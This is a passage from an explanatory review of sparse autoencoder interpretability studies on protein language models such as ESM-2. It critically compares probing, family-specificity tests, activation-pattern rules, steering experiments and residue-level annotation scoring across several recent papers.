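SAE probes can match ESM-2 probes on four tasks even when the SAE loses much of the information needed for others. At layer 8, as at other layers, the SAE probes performed about as well as the ESM-2 probes, but for topoisomerase 2 the SAE missed most of the information behind the predicted contact. None of the four tasks involves contacts, so the probes could not have detected this loss.

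The comparison is also uneven, because the SAE probe has 3.2 times as many inputs as the ESM-2 probe. TopK switches latents on and off, which lets a linear probe draw distinctions that it could not draw from the original vectors. Latents that were only weighted sums of the original inputs would not allow this. Adams and colleagues attribute the better scores on secondary structure to the many latents that correspond to it, but some of the gain might come from the larger, nonlinear input alone. One could test this with an untrained encoder of the same width and k, a control the preprint does not include.

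They also compared the weights of the two helix probes at layer 16. The SAE probe's weights had about six times the variance. They attribute this to more of the latents being individually predictive. However, the size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. If a latent's values are ten times smaller, its weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect. They don't mention rescaling the inputs, so the higher variance is weak evidence for their explanation.

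A latent can have a large weight in a linear probe without representing a cause of the protein's location. L28/2472, one of the top latents for proteins outside the cell, activates only on insect cuticle proteins. Recognising a cuticle protein helps predict that it ends up outside the cell but does not explain how it gets there. The nuclear localization latent is more convincing as an explanation because laboratory work had already established what that signal does.

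Researchers train the probe on top of ESM-2, so it can use information that ESM-2 contains but does not use to predict amino acids. The probe therefore cannot show whether ESM-2 itself uses a latent for those predictions. As Nainani and colleagues argue, showing this requires an intervention that changes the latent and measures the effect on the output.

Reconstruction error and downstream loss would not have resolved these questions either. For text models, *SAEBench* found that better scores on such proxy measures do not reliably improve results in practice. The missing figures would mainly have put an upper bound on how much of ESM-2's behaviour the latents fail to explain.

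### Later probing studies

If the SAE probes did well only because of their extra inputs, they should perform poorly when trained on few examples. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh tested SAE probes this way in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*. They used six laboratory data sets in which researchers had mutated a protein and measured how well each variant worked. For each data set, they fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on related sequences and trained an SAE on its layer 24, with 4,096 latents and k = 128. They trained the probes on only 8, 24, 96 or 384 variants.

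The SAE probes beat the ESM-2 baselines in 58% of the comparisons. With 24 variants of green fluorescent protein, the SAE probe reached an average correlation of 0.38 and the probe on layer 24 reached 0.26, but a probe on ESM-2's output scores did better than both, at 0.43. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Still, the extra inputs did not generally hurt performance, even with so little data, which suggests that the latents organise the information usefully. Tsui and colleagues also found that the SAE did not help where ESM-2 predicted poorly, such as when they trained the probe on variants worse than the natural protein and used it to rank better ones. They expected this, since an SAE only reorganises what the model already contains.

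Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, also predicted melting temperatures, in this case for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. They fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 model on 522 nanobodies, which raised its Spearman correlation on 147 test sequences from 0.695 to 0.780. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 10,240 latents on the last layer, and report that a mean-pooled probe on the latents lost no accuracy. With so few test sequences, the 95% confidence interval for the fine-tuned model's correlation runs from 0.689 to 0.849, so the test could easily miss a small loss.

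Their latents captured more than amino acid counts, and some picked out particular stabilising features, including disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines) and a group of four residues typical of nanobodies. Nanobodies resemble one another much more than proteins from 13 species do, so overall composition is probably less useful to a probe and single positions more useful. Murakami and colleagues then simulated mutations at some of the residues the latents responded to. The calculated changes in stability supported the structural plausibility of the hypotheses they selected, which is stronger evidence than a probe weight but not a laboratory measurement.

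## Judging latents against Swiss-Prot proteins and InterPro families

Adams and colleagues also wanted to classify every latent in an SAE, including those no probe had picked out. They checked whether each latent's activations identify a protein family and examined the pattern they form along the protein chain.

### The family-specificity test

The test uses proteins from Swiss-Prot and labels from InterPro. Swiss-Prot also annotates features of individual residues, such as binding sites, but the test doesn't use those annotations. It scores a latent by which proteins it fires on, regardless of where in each protein it fires.

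The February 2025 preprint by Adams and colleagues gives the procedure:

1. Cluster the Swiss-Prot proteins of up to 1,022 residues at 30% sequence identity and split the result at random into training and test proteins.
2. For each latent, find the protein that activates it most and look up that protein's InterPro family.
3. Try thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, on the latent's normalised activation. Keep the threshold that best predicts membership of the family, as measured by F1.
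4. Compute the F1 score on the held-out test proteins. If it exceeds 0.7, call the latent family-specific.

Scoring on held-out proteins guards against a threshold that fits the training proteins by chance. The choice of family is less reliable because it depends on a single protein. If a latent's top protein is an outlier, the test compares the latent with the wrong family, and the latent will probably fail even if it matches another family perfectly.

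Clustering can also leave a family with very few members, so one protein can change the score a lot. If three members remain in the test set and the latent has no false hits, it scores 0.80 if it finds two of them and 0.50 if it finds one.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the test with two latents. One activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin, and only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. A suitable threshold removes the weak activations, so the latent predicts the family well. The other latent activates on disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in proteins from many families. Its precision is low because most of its activations are outside its top protein's family.

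Adams and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 has learned something like biologists' grouping of proteins by common ancestry. The beta-lactamase latent is consistent with this, but ESM-2 might instead be detecting a stretch of sequence that occurs only in beta-lactamases. The F1 score would be the same in both cases. This matters because Zhang and colleagues found that ESM-2 relies on local motifs when it predicts contacts.

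### Activation patterns and manual inspection

Adams and colleagues wrote rules for a latent's activation pattern along the protein chain. Most of the rules use the median length, across proteins, of the stretch where the latent fires most strongly. Some also use coverage, the share of the sequence on which the latent is active.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dead | No test protein activates the latent |
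| Not enough data | Fewer than 5 proteins activate it |
| Periodic | Over half of the gaps between activations have one of the same two lengths, each protein has more than 10 active stretches, and the strongest stretch is under 10 residues |
| Point | The strongest stretch is 1 residue |
| Short motif | Over 1 and under 20 residues, with coverage below 80% |
| Medium motif | 20 to under 50 residues, with coverage below 80% |
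| Long motif | 50 to under 300 residues, with coverage below 80% |
| Whole | Coverage above 80% |
| Other | None of the above |

The categories can overlap. A latent that fires on every third residue of a long protein fits both "periodic" and "point", and the preprint doesn't state which rule takes priority.

The rules also miss some structure within a pattern. The nuclear localization latent L28/2375 fires at both ends of its signal, but the length rules depend only on the strongest stretch, so its category would not show that the two ends are part of the same signal. Residues far apart in the chain can also touch in the folded protein. To look for such cases, Simon and Zou averaged the activation around each latent's peak, both within two positions along the chain and within 6 Å in the folded structure, and compared both averages with those for randomly shuffled positions.

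To find out what a latent responds to, Adams and colleagues inspected it in InterProt, their online viewer, which aligns the proteins that activate the latent most and colours their structures by activation strength. They used it to recognise latents for bonds between cysteines, for the orientation of side chains and for asparagines in disordered regions. This method can mislead, because a latent that seems to respond to a single feature in its top proteins can respond to a mixture of features at lower activations.

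Simon and Zou tried to reduce both the labour and this bias. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, example proteins from across a latent's range of activation and had it write a description. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. Over 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. But Claude also had those proteins' Swiss-Prot records, so a description could succeed by naming a family listed in the record.

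Most latents remain hard to characterise by either method. One reader of the preprint pointed out that only a small fraction of InterProt's latents have an interesting label, such as "alpha helix". The reader asked whether biologists know too little about proteins to interpret the rest, or whether those latents represent simpler patterns, such as single residues. The preprint's classification doesn't show which explanation is right, because a "point" latent may mark either a trivial pattern or a catalytic residue.

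### How sparsity, width and layer affect the counts

In the sweeps at layer 24, lowering k and increasing the width each produced more family-specific latents. Adams and colleagues suggest that lowering k has this effect because family-specific latents may carry the most salient information for reconstructing ESM-2's vectors, and so remain when few latents can be active.

Adams and colleagues had expected greater width to change the mix of activation patterns too, but the mix stayed about the same. The number of family-specific latents rose with width, which is unsurprising because a wider SAE has more latents of every kind. A rise in their share of all latents would be more informative.

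The number peaks in the early-to-middle layers of ESM-2 and then declines. Latents that fire along long stretches are also more common in earlier layers, while those in later layers tend to fire on shorter ones. Adams and colleagues suggest this may be because the last layers specialise in computing the final probabilities, for which short, specific patterns may be more useful, but they did not test this.

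A high count of matching latents can be misleading as a sign of a good SAE, as with the ProGen2-large SAE with k = 10, which recovered none of the model's loss. According to the model card on Hugging Face, which accompanies a bachelor's thesis, the student also trained an SAE with k = 350 on the same layer and scored both against 734 concepts from UniProt's annotations.

| | k = 10 | k = 350 |
|---|---|---|
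| Share of loss recovered | 0% | 95.6% |
| Concepts matched with F1 above 0.5 | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| Mean F1 per concept | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The ProGen2 SAE with k = 10 matched about twice as many concepts as the one with k = 350. Matching depends only on when latents fire, so a few strong latents can match annotations even when the SAE loses most of the information the model needs. SAEs trained on ESM-2 may behave differently, both because it is a different model and because k = 10 is an extreme setting. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose k by counting family-specific latents.

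### Steering family-specific latents

If a latent represents a family inside ESM-2, changing its value should affect ESM-2's predictions in a way that reflects the family. To test this, Adams and colleagues took the top proteins for each family-specific latent and used BLAST to find similar sequences. They aligned those from the same InterPro category to identify conserved positions, where most members have the same amino acid. Then they fixed the latent at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 times its maximum activation, ran the remaining layers of ESM-2, counted how many residues changed in the output, and found that conserved positions changed least.

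The published averages cover 168 latents, which Adams and colleagues selected based on the experiment's results. They included a latent only if more than 20% of residues stayed the same at strength 0.5. This rule excluded the latents whose steering changed the most residues, which were also the most likely to change conserved positions. The preprint doesn't say how many latents the rule excluded.

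Even for the 168, the result may have a simpler explanation, because conserved positions are usually the easiest for ESM-2 to predict and might be the last to change under any disturbance. Steering unrelated latents by the same amount would show whether the family-specific ones have a different effect, but the February preprint reports no such comparison. Adams and colleagues also ran the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error may have caused some of the changes.

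Simon and Zou ran a smaller steering test with better controls. They added the part of each vector that the SAE misses back to the reconstruction, so that reconstruction error would not affect the results. The test was based on collagen, in which every third residue is glycine. They took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three positions later, and raised the value of a latent at the glycine only. Three latents that normally fire on collagen's repeating glycines made glycine more likely at the hidden position too. Three latents that fire on glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. So the periodic latents influence ESM-2's predictions as their activation pattern suggests, at least for this very simple pattern.

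Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, trained TopK SAEs on a model that generates antibody sequences. They found meaningful latents, but a high correlation between a latent and a concept did not guarantee that steering the latent would control what the model generated. A family-specific latent with an F1 score of 0.9 might likewise have little influence on ESM-2's output.

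### Scoring latents residue by residue

Unlike Adams and colleagues, Simon and Zou scored latents against Swiss-Prot's annotations of individual residues and regions, which cover 433 concepts such as active sites, zinc fingers and disulfide bonds. This method accounts for where in the protein a latent fires, but it has trouble when an annotation covers hundreds of residues and the latent fires on only a few of them.

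One of their latents, for example, fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It never fires outside the annotated domain, so its precision is 1. But the domain is so long that the latent fires on only 1.1% of its residues, which gives an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision by residue and recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the latent fired on at least one of its residues. By this measure, the latent finds all 45 domains in the test set, and its F1 score is 1.

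Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins into two equal sets and counted a latent as matching a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 in both. Up to 2,548 latents per layer passed this test, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons per layer passed, covering 15 concepts. As a control, they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. These SAEs had hundreds of latents for particular amino acids but none for the more complex concepts. The complex matches must therefore come from what ESM-2 learned in training, whereas an amino acid latent could arise without ESM-2 learning anything.

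Simon and Zou's F1 scores are not comparable with those of Adams and colleagues. Simon and Zou measure recall by domain, which is much easier to achieve than recall by residue, but they measure precision by residue, which the family test doesn't require. A latent that fires on every beta-lactamase could get a perfect score on the family test even if it fired at a different, meaningless position in each one.

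In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan and colleagues applied Simon and Zou's scoring to 476 concepts and compared the largest and smallest ESM-2 models in their study. Both SAEs in the table below are TopK, with 20,480 latents and k = 100.

| Concepts matched with F1 above 0.5 | Total | 3 billion parameters | 8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
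| Domains | 256 | 195 | 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 20 | 13 |
| Motifs | 37 | 5 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| All concepts, including other types | 476 | 233 | 95 |

A second type of SAE, whose first latents must rebuild the vector on their own, gave totals of 233 and 72. Model size therefore affected the totals far more than the type of SAE did.

Most of the gain came from domains, which are often characteristic of particular families. In another comment on the preprint by Adams and colleagues, a reader wondered whether larger models divide general latents into more family-specific ones. The domain counts are consistent with that idea, but nobody has yet run the family-specificity test across model sizes. Short motifs gained little, but the list includes only 37 of them, so the comparison is weak.

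All these counts come from particular trained SAEs. Parsan and colleagues caution that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, so their results may depend on the random starting weights and the sample of proteins, and the same applies to the family-specific latents. Repeating the training several times would show which latents reappear, which a biologist would want to know before planning an experiment around one.

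### Patterns and families that the labels miss

A latent can fail these tests because the databases have no suitable label. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's latents. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, biologists had curated only about 350 motifs in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database by 2025, because identifying one takes a lot of laboratory work. If ESM-2 has learned other motifs, comparing its latents with existing labels cannot confirm them.

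Individual proteins can also lack labels they should have, which makes a correct latent look wrong. One of Simon and Zou's latents fires on a conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a group of enzymes. Only one of the proteins that strongly activate it lacked the Swiss-Prot label, and InterPro confirmed that this protein has the motif. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, asked whether a BLAST search would have found the missing label just as well. InterPro already had the label, so this example shows that the latent is accurate but not that it offers anything new.

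A latent can also fail because the label covers a larger or smaller group than the latent does. Suppose a family has 60 members in the test set, and a latent fires on only 30 of its members, which form a real subfamily. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67 and the latent fails. If another latent fires on all 60 members and on all 60 members of a related family, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is again 0.67. Both latents may represent real biological groups, but the test groups them with latents that have no connection to families.

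Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tried to describe latents without depending on database labels. For each residue, they took the surrounding 21 residues in the structure predicted by AlphaFold and computed 44 numbers, such as the curvature of the backbone and the number of contacts. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where a given latent fires. Their score summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and runs from about 0.01 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

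They used SAEs for the smallest ESM-2. At layer 4 of 6, geometry predicted the firing of 93% of latents better than chance. But only 18% of these scored above 0.3, and 6% above 0.6. So for most latents, local shape is related to where they fire but doesn't explain it well.

The method was more useful for separating latents that share a label. Four latents at layer 4 match the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but they fire on different parts of the domain, such as the middle of a group of helices or the segments that connect two groups. At that layer, Setlur and colleagues could distinguish latents by geometry for 78% of the 578 InterPro labels they examined. Adams and colleagues' family-specific latents may also include several for different parts of one family, so the number of these latents isn't a reliable count of the families that ESM-2 represents.

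Setlur and colleagues also applied the trained classifiers to metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA in environmental samples and which often have no annotation. At layer 4, 376 of the 10,240 latents (under 4%) had a median score above 0.5 on these proteins. For those latents, the description holds even where no database label exists. AlphaFold predicted the structures, however, so some of the agreement may be between two models. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and checked a small set of proteins with experimentally determined structures. The 44 numbers also include some information on amino acid composition, although Setlur and colleagues report that backbone shape dominates in the high-scoring cases.

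Laboratory measurements of mutated proteins offer a check that depends less on labels. PREreview's reviewers had asked how latents respond to changes in the sequence, and *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) addresses this. Its researchers selected latents that align with known annotations, such as kinase domains and ATP binding sites. For variants in which one amino acid replaces another, they counted the positions where the variant lowered a latent's activation below normal. The more positions a variant affected in this way, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory assays, though the researchers had not trained the SAEs on the assay data.

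In five assays of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX. Biologists already knew that damage to this region severely impairs kinase activity, so the result links the latents to measured function as well as family membership. But a harmful mutation may disturb many of ESM-2's latents at once, so the correlation alone does not show that the annotated latents have a special role.
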